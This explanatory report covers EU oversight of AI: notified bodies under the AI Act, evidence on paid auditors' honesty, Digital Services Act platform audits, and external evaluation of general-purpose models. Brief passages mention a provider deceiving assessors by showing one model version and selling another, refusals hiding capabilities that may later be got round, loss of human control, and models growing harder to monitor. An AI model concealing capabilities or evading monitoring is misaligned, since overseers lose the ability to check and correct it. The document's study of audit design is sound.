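The European Ombudsman decided the case on 25 November and found no maladministration. *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) records that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, and that standards undergo a meaningful review of their substance before the Commission approves them. She still encouraged the Commission to use the means it has to make the bodies' procedures more transparent, and made a series of suggestions. Her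 office announced the decision two days later in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

The Ombudsman's decision clears the Commission but does not settle whether a private committee should write these rules. The Ombudsman supervises EU institutions, and CEN and CENELEC are private organisations outside her remit. Her suggestions are not binding and came too late for EN 18286, but they could still affect the drafts on bias, data and accuracy if the Commission acts on them before the committee finishes.

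## Who the auditors are, and whether paid auditors tell the truth

While the standards on bias and accuracy remain unfinished, whether a high-risk system passes depends heavily on the assessor's judgement. For the voice-analysis software and the MRI tool, the assessor is a notified body, usually a private company that the provider chooses and pays. Evidence from other industries shows that auditors in this position can produce false reports on a large scale, and that changing who appoints and pays them can fix much of the problem. The AI Act screens notified bodies for independence and competence but does little to change how they are paid.

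### Becoming a notified body

Each member state must have a notifying authority, which examines applicants and monitors the ones it accepts. A testing company that wants to assess emotion-recognition systems, for example, applies in the country where it is established and describes the assessments and types of AI it wants to cover (Articles 28 to 31, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act).

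The company also attaches an accreditation certificate to its application if it has one. Accreditation means that a national accreditation body has confirmed that an assessor meets the standards for a particular kind of work, and Jacobs and colleagues describe it as the preferred way to prove technical competence. For assessments under Annex VII, the European association of accreditation bodies recommends EN ISO/IEC 17065, a standard for organisations that certify products, because the work goes beyond auditing a management system. A company without a certificate can still apply, but Article 29, as reproduced by SpringLex, requires it to supply documents showing that it meets Article 31.

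Article 31 requires the company to be independent of the provider, the provider's competitors and anyone else with an economic interest in the system. Neither the company nor the staff responsible for assessments may be directly involved in designing, developing, marketing or using high-risk AI systems, apart from systems they need for their own operations. They also may not offer consulting that could compromise their judgement. The assessor that rejected the voice software, for example, could explain what was wrong with the training data but could not sell the provider a project to fix the data.

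The auditing company needs permanent access to staff who know the relevant types of AI, the data and the legal requirements. It may subcontract some work if the provider agrees, but must have enough in-house expertise to judge the subcontractor's work. It also needs liability insurance, unless the state takes on the liability.

None of these tests treats the provider's fee as a conflict of interest. The EU's 2008 template for product laws at least bans linking assessors' pay to the number or results of their assessments. Article 31 has no such explicit ban, but its general duty of impartiality would probably rule out a bonus for each client that passes.

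If the company meets the tests, the authority notifies the European Commission and the other member states. They have two weeks to object if the application rested on an accreditation certificate, and two months if it rested on other evidence. If nobody objects, the company can start work. Under *Article 35*, the Commission gives each body a single identification number and publishes a list of the bodies and the activities each may perform.

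The authority has to keep monitoring the body, and can restrict, suspend or withdraw its designation if it no longer meets the requirements. The European Commission can also investigate doubts about a body's competence. The entry check is still lighter than the one for medical devices. According to the Commission, experts from other European countries help examine each applicant in the medical device system. Under the AI Act, other countries mainly get a chance to object afterwards.

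### What the codes allow a body to assess

A designation covers only certain types of AI. The European Union added a list of 22 codes in Annex XIV, which notifying authorities use to define what each body may assess. Eleven codes refer to product laws and three to biometric uses. The other eight describe technologies, such as text processing and generative AI.

An assessor of the voice software would need code AIB 0203 for emotion recognition and AIH 0202 for signal and audio data. An assessor of the MRI tool would need AIP 0111 for medical devices and AIH 0204 for images and video. Requiring both kinds of code makes sense because someone who can test a speech model may not know how a hospital uses scans.

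The technology codes are broad, however. AIH 0401 covers AI agents and all other emerging technologies without their own code. A body could hold this code after showing expertise in just one of these technologies, unless the authority writes a narrower description into the designation.

No code covers the hiring tool's use, because providers in seven of the eight Annex III areas assess themselves. If the Commission extended outside assessment to employment, it would also have to add codes, and auditing companies would have to apply for them. That would take time even if the experts already existed.

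### Two shortcuts for existing product assessors

The 2026 amendment tries to speed up designation for bodies that already assess products such as medical devices or lifts. A body can make a single application and go through one combined assessment for the AI Act and a product law, but only if the product law provides for such a procedure. This option therefore depends partly on changes to other laws. A body designated under several product laws needs to apply only once under the AI Act.

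The second shortcut lets existing product assessors examine high-risk AI before they have an AI Act designation, but they must apply for one by 28 January 2028. They qualify only if their existing notification included a check against four paragraphs of Article 31, which cover independence, conflicts of interest, professional integrity and staff expertise, including knowledge of AI. An authority that approved a company to inspect lifts ten years ago probably didn't check for knowledge of AI, so the shortcut may help fewer bodies than it appears to.

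It is also unclear when the temporary power ends. The recitals describe it as lasting 18 months from 27 July 2026, so it would expire about six months before the high-risk rules for products take effect, which is when it would really be needed. The article only sets a deadline for applying. A body that applies on time but waits another year for designation could apparently continue under the article, though the recitals suggest that it must stop. The article should prevail, because recitals cannot override the text they introduce.

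The voice software's assessor needs a designation for biometrics, and the rules for biometric systems start on 2 December 2027. Neither the shortcut nor the later product deadline therefore helps with this software.

### How many bodies there are

Probably very few bodies, and possibly none, have been designated under the AI Act so far. The best-known candidate is the testing company DEKRA (2026), which announced in March that the Dutch Accreditation Council had accredited it for all three biometric uses. DEKRA called itself the first accredited certification body for such systems and said it was now authorised to assess them. But accreditation is evidence of competence, and a member state must also designate the company. If the Netherlands designates DEKRA, it could be among the first countries with a notified body for AI.

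National governments have caused part of the delay. Member states had to name their authorities by 2 August 2025, when the rules on notified bodies began to apply. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, by 17 June 2026 only nine countries had named both a notifying authority and a market surveillance authority. Twelve had partly done so, and six had named neither. In those six countries, even a testing company with all the experts it needed had no authority to apply to.

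Germany has several large testing companies, but its implementing law passed the Bundesrat, the chamber that represents the states, only in July 2026. In a press release carried by Mittelstand Cafe's *KI-MIG* (2026), the association of the TÜV testing companies welcomed the law and asked for the notification process to be built up quickly. Its members would earn money from these assessments, but they are also the companies most likely to know how ready the authorities are. The Bundesnetzagentur's *Notification* page describes a plan to reuse existing authorities for AI in products, which should save some time.

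### The Gujarat experiment

A provider that finds its auditor too strict can hire a different one next time. Auditors know this, so even an honest one has a financial reason to give the client the benefit of the doubt. The best evidence on how much this matters comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year randomised trial with 473 industrial plants. The law already required these plants to have a yearly environmental audit. In the control group, each plant chose its auditor, negotiated the fee and paid it, as usual. In the treatment group, the researchers changed several things at once:

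- They assigned auditors to plants at random.
- They paid auditors a fixed fee from a central pool, which was higher than the usual market price.
- They sent independent technicians to repeat a random sample of the auditors' measurements, a practice known as back-checking.
- In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accurate readings.

The back-checks found that 59% of plants under the ordinary system exceeded the legal limit for particulates, although auditors had reported only 7%. More than half of the plants that auditors passed were therefore over the limit. The false readings clustered just below it.

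Auditors in the treatment group were about 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as compliant. Plants in that group also polluted less, by about 0.21 standard deviations, and the worst polluters made the biggest reductions. Many audit firms worked for plants in both groups, and the same firm reported more truthfully under the new rules, which makes it hard to blame the false reports on a few dishonest firms. In 2015 the state regulator adopted random assignment of auditors.

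The trial tested several changes together, so we can't tell how much each one contributed. Back-checks alone might have produced most of the effect, or the higher fee might have let auditors do the job properly. Conditions also differ in Europe, where a testing company has a reputation to protect and many other clients, and risks losing its designation if it is caught cheating.

A bigger difference is that AI assessors have more discretion over what to measure. If a Gujarat auditor reported 140 when the true reading was 300, a technician could expose the lie. An AI assessor can be lenient without lying, for instance by accepting overall accuracy as the main metric when recall would have made the system look worse. A back-check would confirm the accuracy figure without revealing the leniency. Until standards or authorities specify more of the criteria, Gujarat's remedy would work less well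 for AI than it did for pollution.

### New York's bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to have an independent auditor examine the tools at least once a year. The auditor calculates the ratio used in the four-fifths rule, by sex and by race or ethnicity. For the hiring tool in the earlier example, the ratio for women would be 0.77. The employer must publish a summary of the results and tell candidates that it uses the tool.

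The employer or vendor can choose and pay the auditor. The city's rules exclude auditors who helped develop the tool or have a financial interest in the company, but an ordinary audit fee does not disqualify them. The law sets no pass mark, so it lets an employer keep using a tool that scores 0.4, although doing so may break discrimination law. An auditor therefore has less reason to falsify the result than auditors in Gujarat did, but the employer has a good reason to avoid publishing one.

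For *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators check 391 employers for the documents the law requires. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The reports are about 5% of the sample, but this is not a compliance rate, because outsiders cannot tell which of the other employers used a tool the law covers. The law applies only if the tool substantially assists or replaces human decisions, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. For *Auditing Work*, Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 people who worked with the law and found that auditors also had trouble getting data from vendors and employers.

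The city did little to find the missing audits. In *Enforcement of Local Law 144*, the New York State Comptroller (2025) found that the responsible department had received only two complaints in two years. When the comptroller's staff tested the city's helpline, three quarters of their calls never reached the right department. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, but the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies.

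This is the closest thing to a real-world test of mandatory audits for the CV screener, but it mostly tested whether employers would get audited at all. It provides little evidence about the auditors' honesty. The AI Act avoids part of the problem by putting the duty on vendors and listing recruitment tools by purpose, but a vendor can still wrongly decide that its system is not on the list.

### The PIP implants

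The EU's product-safety system has had its own notorious failure. Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French manufacturer, filled breast implants with industrial silicone instead of the medical gel it had declared. About 300,000 women around the world received its implants before French inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010. PIP's notified body was TÜV Rheinland, a large and respected testing company. It visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008, always with advance notice. It never had the implants tested or inspected PIP's business records, which could have revealed purchases of the wrong silicone.

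Elisabeth Schmitt, a German woman who had her PIP implants removed, sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in *Schmitt* that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine business records. But if it had evidence that a device might not comply, it had to take all the steps needed to fulfil its obligations. The court held that the rules on notified bodies aimed to protect patients, but left the conditions for compensation to national law. Germany's highest civil court then rejected Schmitt's claim. In 2021 a French appeal court found TÜV Rheinland negligent in a case brought by other women.

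The PIP case shows how little an assessor can discover if it sees only what the company has prepared. Because PIP deceived TÜV Rheinland, the case does not prove that the fee made the assessor lenient. An AI company could deceive its assessor more easily than PIP did, by showing it one version of a model and selling another.

The EU's later Medical Devices Regulation requires unannounced audits at least once every five years, and these will apply to the maker of the MRI tool. Annex VII of the AI Act requires periodic audits but does not require any to be unannounced, so the voice-software company might always know when its assessor is coming.

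### Which remedies the AI Act uses

| Remedy | How it helps | Main weakness | In the AI Act? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random or official assignment | Providers cannot pick a lenient auditor | The assigned auditor may lack the right expertise | Only for a few systems under AI Office supervision |
| Pooled fees | The auditor's income does not depend on pleasing the client | Someone has to set the fees and collect them | No |
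| Back-checks | A false result may come to light | They need clear criteria and cost money | No routine repeat tests, though authorities monitor assessors and can test systems on sale |
| Rotation | Auditors have less time to grow close to a client | Each new auditor has to learn the system | No |
| Liability | A careless auditor may have to pay victims | Victims have to notice the harm and prove the fault | Insurance is compulsory, but national law decides who is liable |
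| Accreditation | It screens out incompetent auditors | It does not change who pays them | Encouraged but not compulsory |
| Published reports | Outsiders can challenge the result | Companies may avoid audits they would have to publish | The certificate goes into the EU database for most Annex III systems, but not the full report |

The remedies work better together. Suppose a lenient verdict would earn an assessor €20,000 in repeat business, and getting caught would cost it €100,000. Leniency then pays whenever the chance of getting caught is below 20%. Back-checks raise that chance, and liability raises the cost. Random assignment removes most of the €20,000, so even a small chance of getting caught would discourage leniency.

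*Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) provides some evidence for rotating auditors. It covers nearly 17,000 audits of factories that supply large brands. Auditors reported fewer violations when they had visited the factory before, and also when the supplier, rather than the buyer, paid for the audit. This was not an experiment, so other differences between the audits may explain part of the gap, but the payment result is consistent with the findings from Gujarat.

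Liability does not depend entirely on an audit finding the problem. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) models a vendor that decides how much to reduce the risk of harm, given the penalties it expects. If penalties require evidence that the vendor partly controls, it may meet only the visible requirements. Liability for actual harm gives it another reason to keep reducing the risk.

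In the model's numerical example, the chance of harm is 60% if the vendor does nothing. With no independent audit, and customers who find it hard to switch, the vendor reduces this only to 37%. With strong audit rights and easier switching, the vendor reduces it to zero, though at those values the audit rights alone would be enough. The numbers are invented, and the model assumes that the vendor cannot influence the independent auditor, an assumption that the evidence from Gujarat casts doubt on. The example illustrates why a captured auditor is so much less useful than an independent one.

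The Act relies most on accreditation and formal independence rules. These should keep out unqualified firms, but TÜV Rheinland's size and expertise did not prevent the PIP scandal. Back-checks would probably be the easiest improvement. An authority could pick one certificate in ten at random and pay a second body to repeat the main tests, without changing who pays for the first assessment. For software this could be fairly cheap, if the first assessor kept the test data and the exact version it tested.

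### Grading an auditor's independence

Article 31 treats independence as something an assessor either has or lacks. Ghanem and Al-Bander propose grading it from 0 to 3 on each of three scales. They designed the scheme for AI agents, but most of it works for other systems too.

The first scale rates auditors by who controls them. A company that reviews itself gets 0, and a second team under the same management gets 1. An outside organisation paid by the company gets 2. An auditor gets 3, the top grade, if someone other than the company appoints and pays it and it has enforceable rights of access. A typical notified body would get 2, and the auditors in Gujarat's treatment group would come close to 3.

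The second scale concerns shared technology. If the assessor searches the provider's test records with an AI agent that runs on the same underlying model as the system under assessment, the agent and the system may miss the same faults. If each misses 20% of faults and their errors are unrelated, both will miss only 4%. With a correlation of 0.5 between their errors, both will miss 12%, and with a perfect correlation the second check adds nothing. Adding more agents doesn't help much, since at a correlation of 0.5, ten of them are equivalent to fewer than two independent auditors.

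The third scale is the evidence scale described earlier, on which ordinary provider-controlled logs score 1. The overall grade is the lowest of the three scores, so an assessment that relies on such logs cannot score above 1, however independent the assessor is.

The overall grade can therefore mislead. If an authority appointed and paid the assessor, and the assessor had enforceable rights of access, the first grade would rise from 2 to 3, but the overall grade would stay at 1 if the logs did not improve. The evidence from Gujarat suggests that such a change could still make reports much more truthful. Ghanem and Al-Bander also report the three separate grades, from which a buyer would learn more.

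They also calculate that a conventional internal audit of an AI agent, using a second agent and the provider's logs, would find only 5.9% of the faults it could in principle detect. That figure depends on assumptions, including that 90% of the second agent's misses have a cause it shares with the first, so the ranking of different audit arrangements is more believable than the percentage. A high grade does not make an audit good, since a perfectly independent auditor can still test the wrong thing.

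### Will there be enough assessors?

Medical devices are the nearest precedent. The EU adopted stricter rules for them in 2017, and the existing notified bodies had to apply for new designations. By October 2022 manufacturers had submitted 8,120 applications for certificates under the new regulation, and notified bodies had issued 1,990, according to the Commission's proposal to extend the deadlines. Legislators extended them to the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on the device, partly because hospitals risked losing products they needed.

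Many of the same organisations will also have to assess AI in medical devices. Taylor (2025) reports in *Euro Roundup* that their association, Team-NB, warned that a shortage of assessors could "massively hinder" the AI Act. Team-NB's members would benefit from faster designation, but the medical-device backlog makes the warning credible.

Demand for AI assessments may be lower than that precedent suggests. Systems already on the market are exempt until their design changes significantly, and providers of biometric systems can assess themselves once they fully apply the relevant standards. A planned reform of the medical-device rules could reduce demand further. The TÜV-Verband, the association of TÜV companies, complained on 3 December 2026 that the version backed by the European Parliament's health committee would reduce independent checks and create exemptions from the AI Act. This would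 ease the shortage by requiring fewer assessments.

The Commission's proposal for the 2026 amendment, available on IPEX, lists planned guidelines on the competences and designation of assessors. Testing companies are also gaining experience through voluntary work. According to the TÜV-Verband's *TÜV-Organisationen bringen KI-Zertifizierung in den Regelbetrieb*, a joint certification programme will start regular operation in 2027 after a pilot whose partners included the police of Baden-Württemberg. The programme should train assessors before the high-risk rules arrive, but some providers will already be paying clients of the companies that later assess them by law.

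A shortage of auditors also reduces the pressure on them to please clients. If only one or two bodies can assess voice software, the provider has almost nowhere else to go, so a strict assessor risks little by refusing a certificate. That pressure should grow as more bodies enter the market and compete for clients. Random assignment and pooled fees would therefore become more useful as capacity improves, but they would probably be easier to introduce now, before a large industry has grown used to choosing its own customers.

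## Outside audits of large platforms and general-purpose models

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires the largest online platforms and search engines, which rely on algorithms, to hire an independent auditor every year. It has already led to more than 40 outside audits, while notified bodies have barely begun work under the AI Act. The most capable general-purpose models face looser rules. The AI Act requires their providers to test them, but leaves the role of outsiders mostly to a voluntary code and private agreements.

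### What a Digital Services Act audit covers

A platform or search engine counts as "very large" if at least 45 million people in the EU, about a tenth of the population, use it each month. Xinhua's *EU puts ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under additional regulatory requirements* (2026) reports 28 designated services. ChatGPT counts as a search engine because it answers users' queries, including by searching the web. It has until January 2027 to meet the extra duties, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. The services designated in April 2023 published their first audits about 19 months later. On that timetable, ChatGPT's first audit would appear in spring 2028.

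The extra duties centre on "systemic risks", which include the spread of illegal content and negative effects on human rights, elections, public health and minors (Peers, *Digital Services Act*, 2026). Article 34 requires each service to assess the risks from its design, algorithms and use, and Article 35 requires it to reduce them. Under Article 37, an auditor then checks whether the service has complied with these duties, the DSA's other due diligence duties, such as handling complaints, and any codes of conduct it has joined. Unlike a conformity assessment, the audit covers a past period of the company's conduct.

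Article 37 sets three specific independence rules:

- The auditor must not have sold the platform other services related to the audited matters in the 12 months before the audit, and must not do so for 12 months afterwards.
- It may not audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row.
- Its fee may not depend on the result.

These rules are stricter than the AI Act's rules for notified bodies, but the platform still chooses and pays the auditor, an arrangement that worked badly in Gujarat.

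The platform must answer the auditor's questions and give it access to relevant data and premises. Deloitte, itself a DSA auditor, points out that this duty extends to information held by contractors, which matters because platforms often outsource content moderation.

### How auditors reach an opinion

Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436 contains the detailed audit rules and requires "reasonable assurance", an auditing term for a high but not absolute level of confidence. For each obligation, the auditor reaches a conclusion of positive, positive with comments, or negative. For example, a platform has to tell people what it decided about content they reported. The conclusion might be positive if it sends these notices promptly, positive with comments if the notices are prompt but a little hard to read, and negative if it never sends many of them.

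The auditor also gives an overall opinion, which must be negative if even one conclusion is negative. This makes the overall opinion nearly useless for comparing platforms. Google reports that in the second round the accounting firm EY found its five services compliant with 331 of 352 obligations, or 94%. With about 70 obligations per service, a service that had an independent 94% chance of passing each one would pass them all only about 1% of the time. Failures are not independent in practice, but a platform can follow nearly all the rules and still receive a negative overall opinion.

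Within a month of receiving an audit report that is not fully positive, the platform must adopt an audit implementation report. This explains how it will follow the auditor's recommendations, or why it will not and what it will do instead. The platform must publish both reports within three months of receiving the audit report. The second audit of the social network X covered 24 August 2024 to 30 June 2025, and X dates the audit report to 1 September. Platforms published that round's reports in late November, when some of the audited conduct was 15 months old.

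### The results so far

KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) is the most complete count of the first two rounds of audits, though KPMG audits some of the platforms itself.

| | 2024 round | 2025 round |
|---|---|---|
| Services with a published audit | 19 | 23 |
| Negative overall opinion | 16 (84%) | 19 (83%) |
| Conclusions on single obligations: positive | 72% | 79% |
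| Positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Negative | 11% | 6% |

In the 2025 round, the adult site Stripchat got the only fully positive overall opinion, and Snapchat's was positive with comments. Facebook and Instagram got no overall opinion. The shopping platform Temu and the adult site XNXX had not published an audit by December 2025. Platforms most often failed on the notices described above, which must arrive promptly and explain how to contest the decision. Auditors gave a negative conclusion on this duty in 43% of the reports.

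The fall in negative conclusions from 11% to 6% probably reflects some progress. However, the three shares add up to 100% in both years, so they apparently leave out obligations on which the auditor reached no conclusion. If an auditor declines to judge an obligation that the platform was failing to meet, the platform's record improves without any change in its behaviour.

The third round of audits was still incomplete on 1 December 2026, so there are no totals yet. Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* explains that this round is wider in scope because auditors must now also check whether platforms that signed the EU's code of conduct on disinformation comply with it.

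In one early result from this round, Pornhub's auditor, FTI Consulting, rated it non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row, as Scott and Jahangir (2026) report in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*. Pornhub had again refused to verify ages across its whole site, arguing that verification would push people towards less safe alternatives and threaten adults' privacy. FTI rejected this argument. So a paid auditor can repeatedly find against its client, but the client can ignore the finding because only the Commission can make the platform change its conduct.

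### What auditors declined to judge

In the first round, EY reached no conclusion on 14 provisions for Facebook, including the core duties to assess and reduce systemic risks. EY said the Commission was investigating Facebook and might hold important evidence that EY had not seen. Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, traces this approach to guidance from an industry group whose members include EY, Deloitte, KPMG and BDO. EY, Deloitte and KPMG carried out 17 of the first 19 audits. Albert suspects that the firms also fear liability if the Commission later contradicts them.

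Holznagel (2025), in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, finds no legal basis for these gaps. EY wrote that Facebook had cooperated fully, so lack of access was not the obstacle. The auditors could cite Article 37(5), which requires an auditor that cannot reach an opinion to explain why, but that provision seems meant for missing evidence. Some regulator might always know more than the auditor, so if that were reason enough to withhold an opinion, no auditor could ever give one.

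The audits have gaps where an outside opinion would be most useful. On 3 December 2026 the Commission reached a preliminary finding that Meta had not properly assessed or reduced the risk of scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. According to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), the risk stayed largely unchanged through the company's first four annual risk assessments. Meta can still contest the finding. If it holds, EY could have raised the problem two years earlier, in 2024, but it withheld judgement on Meta's duties to assess and reduce such risks.

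In the first round of audits, FTI Consulting judged X's compliance even with duties that the Commission was already investigating. It found that X had not properly assessed how its recommender systems, advertising and use of data contributed to systemic risks. X said a separate assessment of the data risks existed, but did not give it to FTI. X then refused to follow FTI's recommendations, citing the Commission's investigation, and hired BDO for the next audit. BDO gave no conclusion on the duties under investigation.

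Albert asks whether this is "audit capture", in which auditors come to depend on the companies they examine. Of the 19 services with two published audits, only X and AliExpress had changed auditors, and X did so after the harshest report of the round. A platform may have good reasons to change, and the DSA requires it after ten years. After the change, according to KPMG, X received no negative conclusion on any individual obligation, but BDO still gave it a negative overall opinion because of the number of open investigations. The auditors of Facebook and Instagram responded to the same problem by giving no overall opinion, which makes the headline results hard to compare.

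### Criteria borrowed from the platform

The DSA gives auditors vague criteria, such as whether a platform acts against users who "frequently" post illegal content. Holznagel expected auditors to explain what such words require, but EY's contract with Meta ruled out opinions on legal interpretation. In its audit of Facebook, EY mostly copied the text of the law and added Facebook's own definition where there was one. Facebook defines "frequently" as at least seven violations in a year, which leads to a 24-hour block. An auditor who accepts that definition can check only whether Facebook follows its own rule.

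*Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) compares how auditors of YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok tested the same duties. One duty bans advertising based on profiling if the platform knows "with reasonable certainty" that the user is a minor. Meta's auditor accepted the ages that users stated, so a 13-year-old who claimed to be 20 would count as an adult. YouTube's auditor reported that the platform sorted minors from adults with reasonable accuracy, but gave no method or figures. TikTok's auditor gave no opinion on a related duty to protect minors generally, because of a Commission investigation.

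The comparison also suggests that a platform can fare worse when its auditor admits the limits of an audit. TikTok's auditor, KPMG, said it could not tell whether users' settings had properly changed their recommendations throughout the year, because it lacked evidence on all the changes to the system. Solarova and colleagues found that TikTok received negative conclusions where its auditor acknowledged such limits, while other platforms received positive ones based on claims with little visible support. They read only the public versions of four reports from the first round, so the missing evidence may be in confidential annexes. The DSA Observatory's *DSA Audits* describes eight platforms that were all found to comply with the duty to let users label paid posts, although their auditors had interpreted that duty differently.

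The first-round audits also included only limited testing. They followed ISAE 3000, an international standard for assurance work outside financial statements, under which auditors inspect documents, watch procedures, question staff, seek confirmation from third parties and repeat procedures themselves. These methods work much better for an approval process that stays the same all year than for a recommender system that keeps learning from new data and that engineers keep changing.

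Solarova and colleagues propose that auditors also run automated accounts that imitate users. To test the ban on profiling minors, for instance, an auditor could create pairs of accounts with a stated age of 15, have one account in each pair watch football videos and the other make-up videos, and check whether the platform shows them different advertisements. The test does not rely on the platform's description of its own system, which can be wrong. In one study that Solarova and colleagues cite, TikTok said it had shown certain accounts 34% of their videos because the user had commented on similar ones, but those accounts had never commented on anything. However, small choices, such as session length, can change the result, so auditors would have to fix and publish them in advance.

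EY, KPMG and Deloitte each stated in their audit reports that they gave no opinion or assurance on the design, operation and monitoring of the algorithmic systems, according to Holznagel. In the second round of audits, KPMG counted no negative conclusions on the rules for recommender systems. Those rules mostly concern what users are told and which options they get, so a platform can comply with them while its algorithm promotes harmful videos.

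The rules explain some of this caution. The delegated regulation requires tests of algorithms only where the auditor has reasonable doubts, and in 2024 there was no agreed benchmark for a good systemic risk assessment. Holznagel replies that journalists, researchers and whistleblowers had already given auditors plenty of reason for doubt. *Commission seeks feedback on Digital Services Act* announced that the European Commission is gathering evidence for its evaluation of the law. The Commission could improve the audits with fairly little effort by stating that an open investigation is no reason to withhold a conclusion.

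### The first point of entry for AI inside platforms

These weaknesses now matter for the AI Act too. Recital 32 of the EU's published Digital Omnibus on AI makes the DSA's risk assessment, risk reduction and audit the "first point of entry" for assessing AI systems that are, or are part of, a very large platform or search engine. If a social network adds a chatbot, officials are supposed to assess it first through the network's DSA documents.

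The Commission supervises both the largest platforms and the AI built into them, so starting with the existing documents saves the company from explaining the same risks twice. The recital still allows the AI Office to investigate breaches of the AI Act afterwards, and it does not exempt high-risk systems from conformity assessment.

The DSA documents may not be very informative, though. X is under investigation over the risk of its chatbot Grok generating sexual images of people without their consent. Scott and Jahangir found that X's 2026 risk assessment acknowledges that AI features make such images cheaper to produce, but mostly treats them as content made elsewhere. If an auditor checks only whether X followed its own assessment procedure, or gives no conclusion because of the investigation, the AI Office will learn little about Grok from the audit.

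Under the recital, authorities also need the company's consent to use information obtained under one of the two laws to enforce the other. The AI Office can read the published audit, but it would presumably need consent to rely on the confidential version, which is most likely to contain the technical detail.

### What Article 55 requires for the most capable models

A DSA audit of ChatGPT will examine the service. The model that generates its answers comes under the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models with systemic risk, which Nannini and colleagues describe as those above the compute threshold or designated by the Commission. Article 55 gives their providers four duties:

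- They must evaluate the model with standardised, state-of-the-art methods. This includes adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model do something harmful.
- They must assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level.
- They must track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay.
- They must protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattacks.

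Article 55 does not require an outside evaluator. A recital mentions independent external testing, but only as one option alongside internal testing. The Act also does not provide for a notified body, certificate or pre-release approval for these models. The law therefore does not require the developer of one of the world's most powerful models to get the kind of outside assessment that the vendor of a voice-analysis tool may need before selling it.

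Most of the detail is in the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), which independent experts drafted in a process run by the AI Office. Its Safety and Security chapter applies to models with systemic risk. Signing is voluntary. A provider that signs can rely on the code to show that it complies with Article 55 until a harmonised standard is available. A provider that does not sign must show the Commission another adequate means of compliance. A signatory that skipped an external evaluation would break a commitment, but the Commission could fine it only for breaching the Act.

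### External evaluators under the code

The chapter singles out four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. Signatories test for these themselves and, with two exceptions, also bring in qualified, independent external evaluators.

The first applies if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than one the provider has already assessed and found acceptable. Broadly, the new model must score no more than negligibly higher on relevant benchmarks, and there must be no other sign that it poses a greater risk. A smaller, cheaper version of an existing model could qualify, but a new flagship model that is clearly better at hacking should not.

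The second applies if the provider cannot find a qualified evaluator despite looking early, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days. The provider then has to account for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. Since the provider also judges whether applicants are qualified, a company wanting to avoid outsiders could set its requirements very high. It would have to justify the result to the AI Office, which receives a report for each model that includes either the external evaluators' reports or the reason there are none.

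Evaluators should get adequate time and access. Where appropriate, this includes the model's written reasoning, its internal calculations and a version with few or no safety restrictions. The last is useful because refusals can hide what a model is able to do. A model that refuses to explain how to culture a dangerous virus might still be able to, and someone may later find a way round the refusal.

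After release, signatories also give a suitable number of outside evaluators free access and promise not to retaliate against those who follow certain rules. The code's clearest protection for publication is that signatories may not normally delay publishing these evaluators' findings for more than 30 business days, unless publishing sooner would materially increase the risk. The reports in the model file go to the AI Office, and the public may see only a summary.

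AI providers still do most of the checking themselves. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) examines the four roles that signatories must assign, including "risk assurance", which means checking that the company's own risk management works. Backers of an open letter to EU leaders, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, complain that the most demanding duties rest on providers' own declarations, as Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. They ask the EU to build the capacity to check claims about evaluation results and the computing power used in training.

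### The AI Office's own power to evaluate

Article 92 of the AI Act allows the AI Office to evaluate a general-purpose model without the provider's consent. The office may do this to check whether the provider complies with the Act, if the information it has already requested is not enough. It may also do so to investigate systemic risks, particularly after a warning from the Act's panel of independent scientists.

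The Commission can appoint outside experts to evaluate a general-purpose model, and can demand access to it through its programming interface or by other technical means, including access to source code. It can fine a provider that refuses. An expert with this access who is appointed and paid by the Commission would probably earn the top grade for independence on Ghanem and Al-Bander's scale.

The weakness of Article 92 is that it permits an evaluation but does not require one, so a model can reach millions of users without being evaluated. The AI Office also needs people who can test models competently. In November 2026 the Commission was still gathering information. Uuk reports that it had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming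 technically harder to monitor.

### METR at Anthropic and four assessors at OpenAI

Two companies went further in autumn 2026 by letting outside evaluators work inside them. On 15 October Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six staff of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, access similar to an employee's. In mid-November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The table compares these arrangements with the EU's.

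| Arrangement | Status | Who chooses the examiner | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DSA audit (Article 37) | Required by law | The platform | Relevant data and premises | The platform must publish the report, but may remove confidential information |
| External evaluation under the code | Voluntary commitment | The provider | Whatever is adequate for the risk | The report goes to the AI Office |
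| AI Office evaluation (Article 92) | Legal power, used at the AI Office's discretion | The Commission | Interface, source code and other technical means | Article 92 sets no duty to publish |
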